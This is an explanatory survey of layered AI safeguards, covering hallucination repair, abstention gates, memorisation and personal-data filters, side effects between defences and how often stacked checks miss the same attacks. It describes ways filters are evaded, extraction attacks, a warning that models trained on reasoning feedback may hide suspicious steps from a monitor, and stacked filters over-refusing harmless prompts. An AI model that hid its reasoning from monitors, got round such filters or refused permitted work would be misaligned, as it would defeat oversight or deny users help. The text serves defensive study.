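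Once the software has found unsupported claims, it can delete them, replace them with a sentence from the source, or have a model rewrite them. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares these three methods. In one case, a claim combined an unsupported date with the correct length of a prison sentence. Deletion removed both, while the other two methods kept the correct length. In another case, the software replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a sentence about its menu.

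Rewriting reduced the share of answers with hallucinations by 28.4 percentage points when a Qwen model was the judge, by 20.9 points with a Llama model, and by only 1.5 points with a Gemma model. Deletion left fewer hallucinations than rewriting under all three judges. Because the judges' results differ so much, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Deletion is probably safer for drug doses, provided the assistant tells the nurse that something is missing.

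### An external abstention gate

Training can reward a model for admitting uncertainty, but an operator can also have separate software withhold weak answers. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested a gate that combines three signals, each between 0 and 1. A is the share of three sampled answers that agree with the majority. P is how closely the answer to a reworded question matches the original. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied documents. The gate calculates

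S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

The main test used three older models and only 50 questions, ten of each of five types. The models were supposed to answer the first type and abstain on the other four, which included cases where the documents lacked the answer or contradicted each other.

| Method | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 50% | 38% | 30% |
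| Gate | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Instruction to abstain when evidence is insufficient | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of all questions on which the model hallucinated. Hintsanen concludes that neither method is enough alone. That may be true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but for the two newer models, adding the gate to a plain instruction gave no further improvement. The instruction did make those two models decline one of the ten questions they should have answered, and the gate never caused this. With only ten questions of each type, even a perfect result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 26%.

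The gate was weakest when documents conflicted, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still hallucinated on seven of the ten questions of this kind. The models chose one document's answer and kept to it. Their signals were at least A = 0.67, P = 0.46 and C = 0.26, which give S ≈ 0.54, just low enough to pass. Agreement and word overlap can't reveal that another document says the opposite.

In a second test, with 100 questions and no documents, the gate blocked 98% to 100% of answers. With just the instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on only 62%. But this test counted every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Having no documents also sets C to 0, which makes the threshold much harder to pass.

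### Blocking copied text

Privacy filters check for text that the assistant should not reveal, whether or not it is true. The simplest kind compares each output with the training data and rejects long matches. In 2022, GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, had an optional filter of this kind that blocked output that matched about 150 characters of public code.

*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a stricter filter, MemFree, which works during decoding. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether the token would complete a sequence of, say, ten tokens that occurs in the training data. If so, MemFree sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another. For speed, it stores the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally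 reports a false match.

For an 800-gigabyte training set, the table took up only 1.6 gigabytes because it left out sequences that occurred just once. Including every sequence increased it to 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller table misses text that occurs only once, such as many patients' notes, and so does deduplication. A clinic has far less text and could store every sequence, but the filter would then also block harmless template phrases that appear throughout medical records.

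Even a filter that catches every exact match lets near-copies through. Suppose a note reads "Patient reports chest pain after climbing two flights of stairs", and each word is one token. A filter that blocks ten-token matches will block "stairs", so the model writes "steps" instead and still reveals the patient's symptoms. If the model changes every tenth token, it can reproduce 90% of a document without a ten-token match.

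Ippolito and colleagues found that when MemFree blocked the exact text, models produced near-copies with spelling errors, changed punctuation or "&" in place of "and", without any prompting from an attacker. Users could also get past Copilot's filter easily. It stopped the model from completing a famous function from the video game *Quake*, but the model wrote out the function when the prompt used French variable names or the marks that begin a comment in another programming language. Looser matching would catch more near-copies but also block more original text.

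The general problem persists in newer systems. In *Extracting books from production language models*, two of the four commercial models reproduced long passages of a novel without a jailbreak, despite their developers' safeguards. A strict filter may even allow a form of membership inference. If the assistant can repeat any sentence except one, a user can guess that the blocked sentence was in the training data.

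### Blocking personal details

Another kind of filter looks for personal details whatever their source, so it can catch a phone number from a retrieved letter that a filter built from the training data would miss. *Survey* (Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) lists names, dates of birth, addresses, phone numbers and job titles among the details it should look for. The filter replaces each one with a placeholder or withholds the answer.

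Users can easily evade fixed-pattern filters at this stage too, for example by asking the assistant to write the digits of a phone number as words. A trained model can recognise more variations, and running it on a single answer is more practical than running it on trillions of tokens of pretraining text. But neither method is likely to detect that a description of a small town's only vet identifies the vet. Jegorova and colleagues point out that a rare combination of diagnoses can also identify a patient.

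The filter also has to account for who is asking. A doctor needs to see a patient's name and date of birth, so a filter that always removes them would make the assistant useless for clinical work. The clinic could apply the filter to receptionists' queries and switch it off for the patient's own doctor. This requires the same access rules as the document store.

### Personal details that the model invents

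A model can also make up information about a real person. Bellemans and colleagues mention a well-known case in which ChatGPT falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Such a hallucination can harm its subject as much as a leak, so LINDDUN4GenAI, a catalogue of privacy threats that they discuss, lists fabricated personal data as a separate threat.

People can normally ask an organisation to show, correct or erase the data it holds about them. When a model invents an accusation, there is no such record. The developer could not have deleted the accusation from the training data, and differential privacy, which limits the influence of existing records, would not have prevented it. MemFree wouldn't block it either, since it matches no training text.

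Only later stages can act on an accusation that the model invents about a named person. Post-training can make the model more likely to say that it has no information about a person. At inference, repeated sampling may show that the accusation changes each time, unless the model repeats the same error. Claim verification is more promising, because the software can withhold any allegation about a named person that it can't trace to a reliable source. The criteria for reliable sources must be strict, since otherwise a website that has published the model's invention would appear to confirm it.

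As a last resort, the operator can block every answer that contains the person's name. This stops the accusation, but it also blocks true statements about that person and about everyone else with the same name.

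## How defences at different stages help or undermine one another

A clinic will usually want several defences at once, but a defence against one failure can make another more likely. Adversarial training, for example, makes a classifier harder to fool with altered images, but it also makes membership inference easier. A mole classifier trained this way would therefore reveal more about whose photographs it had learned from.

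### Overfitting and memorisation as common causes

Duddu and colleagues argue that such side effects come from a model's overfitting, which they measure as the gap between its accuracy on training data and on new data, and from its memorisation of particular records. A defence can increase, reduce or depend on these properties, and any change in them makes some attacks easier and others harder.

They split the two properties into smaller factors, such as the number of parameters, how near the training records lie to the boundary between two labels, and how differently the model behaves on records it has and has not seen. To predict a side effect, they list the factors that a defence and an attack share. If the defence moves one of these factors in the direction that helps the attack, the attack should get easier.

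Adversarial training makes membership inference easier because it increases the difference between how a model behaves on its training records and on other records. The model has to classify many altered versions of each training image correctly, so it fits its decision boundary closely around those images. Larger models leak more membership information, while a larger training set reduces the leak.

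This prediction depends on judgement, though. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them imply a smaller leak. Duddu and colleagues resolve such conflicts by using expert knowledge to decide which factor matters most for the attack. This gives the right answer here, but such a flexible method can explain known results more easily than it can predict new ones.

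Differential privacy makes membership inference harder, but it can make a classifier more vulnerable to adversarial inputs. DP-SGD, the usual method, tends to leave training records closer to the decision boundary, so smaller alterations to them can change the classifier's answer. Some privately trained classifiers seem robust only because attackers can't use their gradients, and attacks that don't need gradients still succeed. The evidence is mixed, since one study in the survey found that DP-SGD can produce robust models with the right settings.

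Private training widens the gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, and stricter privacy guarantees widen it further. A mole classifier might therefore lose the most accuracy on skin types that are rare in its training photographs.

Cleaning the data can backfire too. Deleting the unusual records that a model memorises most is meant to protect them, but a model retrained without them memorises other records, which become more exposed than before. The deleted records may also come disproportionately from minorities.

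### Two predictions tested on census data

Duddu and colleagues used their framework to predict two interactions that nobody had studied, choosing ones for which they already had code. They first predicted that making a classifier fairer between groups would make it harder to reconstruct a person's record from its output. The classifier used ten facts about a person to predict whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. During training, a second network tried to infer race and sex from the classifier's predictions, and the classifier learned to prevent this.

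The error in the reconstructed records rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.0%. With 20 or 30 facts per person, fairness made almost no difference to the error. The framework predicted this as well, because longer records are harder to reconstruct anyway.

They also predicted that publishing explanations would reveal the make-up of the training data. The explanations scored how much each fact had contributed to a prediction, and the attacker used these scores to guess whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training set. Guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time with 15 facts per person, and 50% to 60% with 35, depending on the type of explanation. Larger models leaked more. The experiment had no attacker who saw only the predictions, so it doesn't show how much the explanations added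 to the leak.

### Side effects in language models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, studied 32 language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, each with a defence against harmful content, bias or privacy leakage. They measured how each defence changed the other two risks. Of 166 comparisons, 83 showed a significant increase in another risk, 45 a significant decrease, and 38 were inconclusive.

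In the 18 models that the researchers trained themselves, defences against bias had the worst side effects, raising other risks in 22 cases and lowering them in 8. Defences against harmful content more often helped, raising other risks in 9 cases and lowering them in 17. For instance, preference tuning for safety significantly reduced compliance with direct requests for private information in two of the three models.

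Privacy defences had mixed effects on compliance with harmful instructions. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the unlearning method NPO raised compliance by 35%, while RMU, another unlearning method, lowered it by 8%. When the same model was instead fine-tuned on school mathematics for the same number of steps as NPO, compliance fell by 6%, so further training alone does not explain the increase. A separate model trained with differential privacy at an ε of 8 complied 17% more often than its original. All these changes are relative to each model's starting rate.

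Weak tests can miss such effects. After one model unlearned harmful behaviour, it answered direct requests for private information as before, but an extraction attack recovered 60% more email addresses. The clinic should therefore repeat its strongest privacy tests after any change to the assistant's refusals.

The researchers ran each model five times with different random seeds. A significant result therefore shows that two particular models differ, not that applying the defence again would have the same effect. The same defence often had opposite effects on different models, so the totals are more useful as a reason to test than as a prediction of the result.

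Training can also undermine a check at inference. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of trouble. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *Second Key Update*, warn that training a model on feedback about its reasoning may teach it to hide the suspicious steps while still producing the unwanted output. The monitor would then report fewer problems even though the model was no safer.

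### Hallucination, refusal and privacy

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) measured hallucination, which Meng and colleagues did not, and found that making a model more truthful can weaken its refusals. They identified a direction in Llama-3-8B's activations that was associated with false answers, then pushed the activations the opposite way. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and the last two columns show how often harmful requests succeeded on two other tests.

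| Strength of the push | Correct on TruthfulQA | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

A weak intervention had little effect, good or bad. The researchers attribute the conflict to attention heads that contribute to both false answers and refusals. When they suppressed 20 of these heads in the original model, it complied with harmful requests much more often.

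A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that steering the model away from hallucination makes it more willing to answer anything. In one of the paper's examples of a "truthful" reply, the model gives crime rates of 3,444.6, 5,444.6 and 2,444.9 per 100,000 for three groups, figures that look invented. Whichever explanation is right, an operator who steers a model this way should test its refusals again.

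Differentially private training makes hallucination more common and may also make false statements harder to catch. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* reports that privately trained models tended to repeat the same false statements. Checks that rely on disagreement between answers, such as semantic entropy, would miss these. But private training also makes a model's predictions less certain, which should increase disagreement. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

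A developer who watches only the training loss can also miss the damage. Privately fine-tuned models were often better than ordinary ones at predicting the text of articles, but they made fewer correct claims when they wrote articles.

### Filtering combined with circuit breaking

Some defences compensate for each other's weaknesses. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether their filtered models, which had learned little about hazardous biology, could still use such information when someone supplied it. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but easy with it.

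The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in their input, because filtering had removed knowledge but not the ability to use information they were given. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on harmful text, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts.

Filtering and circuit breaking together did best across most of the attacks. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models more resistant to prompts with worked examples and to direct interference with their activations. On the other tests, the combination did about as well as either defence alone. But no model withstood further training combined with supplied text, so the two defences don't provide an independent barrier against someone who can modify the model.

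A second addition to the filter failed. The researchers gave models documents with deliberately false information about hazardous biology, expecting this to suppress the real knowledge further, but it often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess answers to test questions, and that the scattered falsehoods did not add up to a coherent false belief.

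### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Bengio and colleagues describe defence in depth as four layers. The first is training interventions, including data filtering, and the second is classifiers and other safeguards around the deployed model. The third is monitoring after release, for example with watermarks that help investigators trace AI-generated content. The fourth is society's ability to resist and recover from harm. A diagram shows the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where a threat gets through only if there is a hole in its path in every slice.

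Engineers have long used layered defences in nuclear power, where plants need surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable operation. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs them too, because no single technique is safe enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) objects that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". Layers help less when they fail on the same inputs.

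Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1%

If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through and the second and third layers add nothing. For two layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula

P = p₁p₂ + ρ · √( p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) )

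where ρ is the correlation between the misses. With two 10% layers, P is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

Layers can miss the same attacks even if they work in unrelated ways, because some attacks are simply harder to stop. Imagine that every layer misses 1% of easy attacks and 91% of hard ones, and that one attack in ten is hard. Each layer then misses 10% overall. But even if the layers fail independently within each group, the share that gets past all three is

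0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ ≈ 7.5%

This is 75 times the figure from simple multiplication, and almost all of it consists of hard attacks. An attacker who knows which attacks are hard will use only those, and about three-quarters of them will succeed.

### How often real layers miss the same thing

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between checks on AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of a proposed action, and the others were language models acting as judges. The test included 560 actions that the checks were supposed to block.

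| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln P / ln g

where P is the share that all the checks miss and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges, n is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge was worth about a third of a layer. The rules and one judge were worth about two full layers. A judge from another company fitted the same pattern, which suggests that changing the supplier helps less than changing the type of check.

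A check's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to other checks. An extra set of rules reduced the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. When Yang counted a referral to a human reviewer as a miss, adding the original rules to three judges stopped 17 to 28 more dangerous actions, depending on the judges, while adding a fourth judge stopped 0 to 13 more.

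An independent layer can still be weak. The rules missed 52.9% of a collection of actions outside their intended scope. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Yang also could not determine how much of the overlap between judges came from hard cases, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around an older open-weight model, using attackers who adapted to each defence, and found that one safeguard provided nearly all the protection. The others failed on many of the same harmful requests, but this overlap could come mostly from the requests rather than from any similarity between safeguards, because two separate runs of the attack with no safeguards also succeeded on many of the same requests. Even the best safeguard failed several times as often against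 a different kind of attack.

Testing safeguards separately can give a misleading picture of how well they work together. An attacker may need a different prompt for each safeguard, and there may be no single prompt that gets past them all. But a safeguard that alters the prompt also changes what the next one receives. In the comparisons precise enough to tell, separate tests underestimated how many attacks got through the whole system.

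False refusals also accumulate. If three filters each independently block 1% of harmless questions, together they block almost 3%. On a set of harmless prompts meant to expose excessive caution, the whole system refused 83%, compared with the 60% implied by separate tests of the seven safeguards.

### Which combinations are available to whom

The choice of layers depends on access to the model.

| Stage | Developer of a hosted model | Publisher of an open-weight model | Customer who controls only prompts and filters |
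|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Yes | Yes, before release | No |
| Training | Yes | Yes, but others can train the model further | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Mainly by deleting parts before release | No |
| Inference | Yes | Only as software that users may leave out | Prompts, and filters on inputs and outputs |
| Repairs after release | Yes | Only in new versions | Only to its own prompts and filters |

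The developer of a hosted model can combine data, training, architecture and inference defences, repair them after release and monitor use. If it filters dangerous biology out of the training data and also puts classifiers around the model, a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers reaches a model that contains little dangerous information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the filtered model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage in this setting. The developer could give trusted researchers access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. Circuit breaking on the same subject would stop the model from using those papers, so the developer would probably need a separate version for trusted users.

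The publisher of an open-weight model has to rely on defences that remain in the downloaded parameters. Filtering training data and circuit breaking are a sensible pair, but circuit breaking helps mainly while people use the model as published, whereas filtering also hinders those who train it further. Someone can still supply the removed text, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find it with a search tool could also read it without the model, which limits how much the model adds. Publishers can also embed a watermark in the parameters, which may help investigators trace a modified copy but does not prevent misuse.

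A customer who rents a model can still choose checks that fail in different ways. Yang's results suggest that pairing a language-model judge with fixed rules is better than buying a second judge. For the clinic, the rules could block any dose above the maximum in an approved table, while the judge looks for advice that is dangerous for other reasons. Telling the model to abstain when the documents lack an answer worked well in Hintsanen's small test, so it is also worth trying before a more elaborate filter.

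The customer can't inspect the provider's safeguards, so it can't tell in advance whether its own filters will miss the same attacks. It needs to test the complete system, and test it again when the provider changes the model. Such changes are easy to overlook. In 50 of 112 batches, Yang received a different version of one of the judge models requested, and in 36 of those batches the only sign was a version name recorded with each reply.
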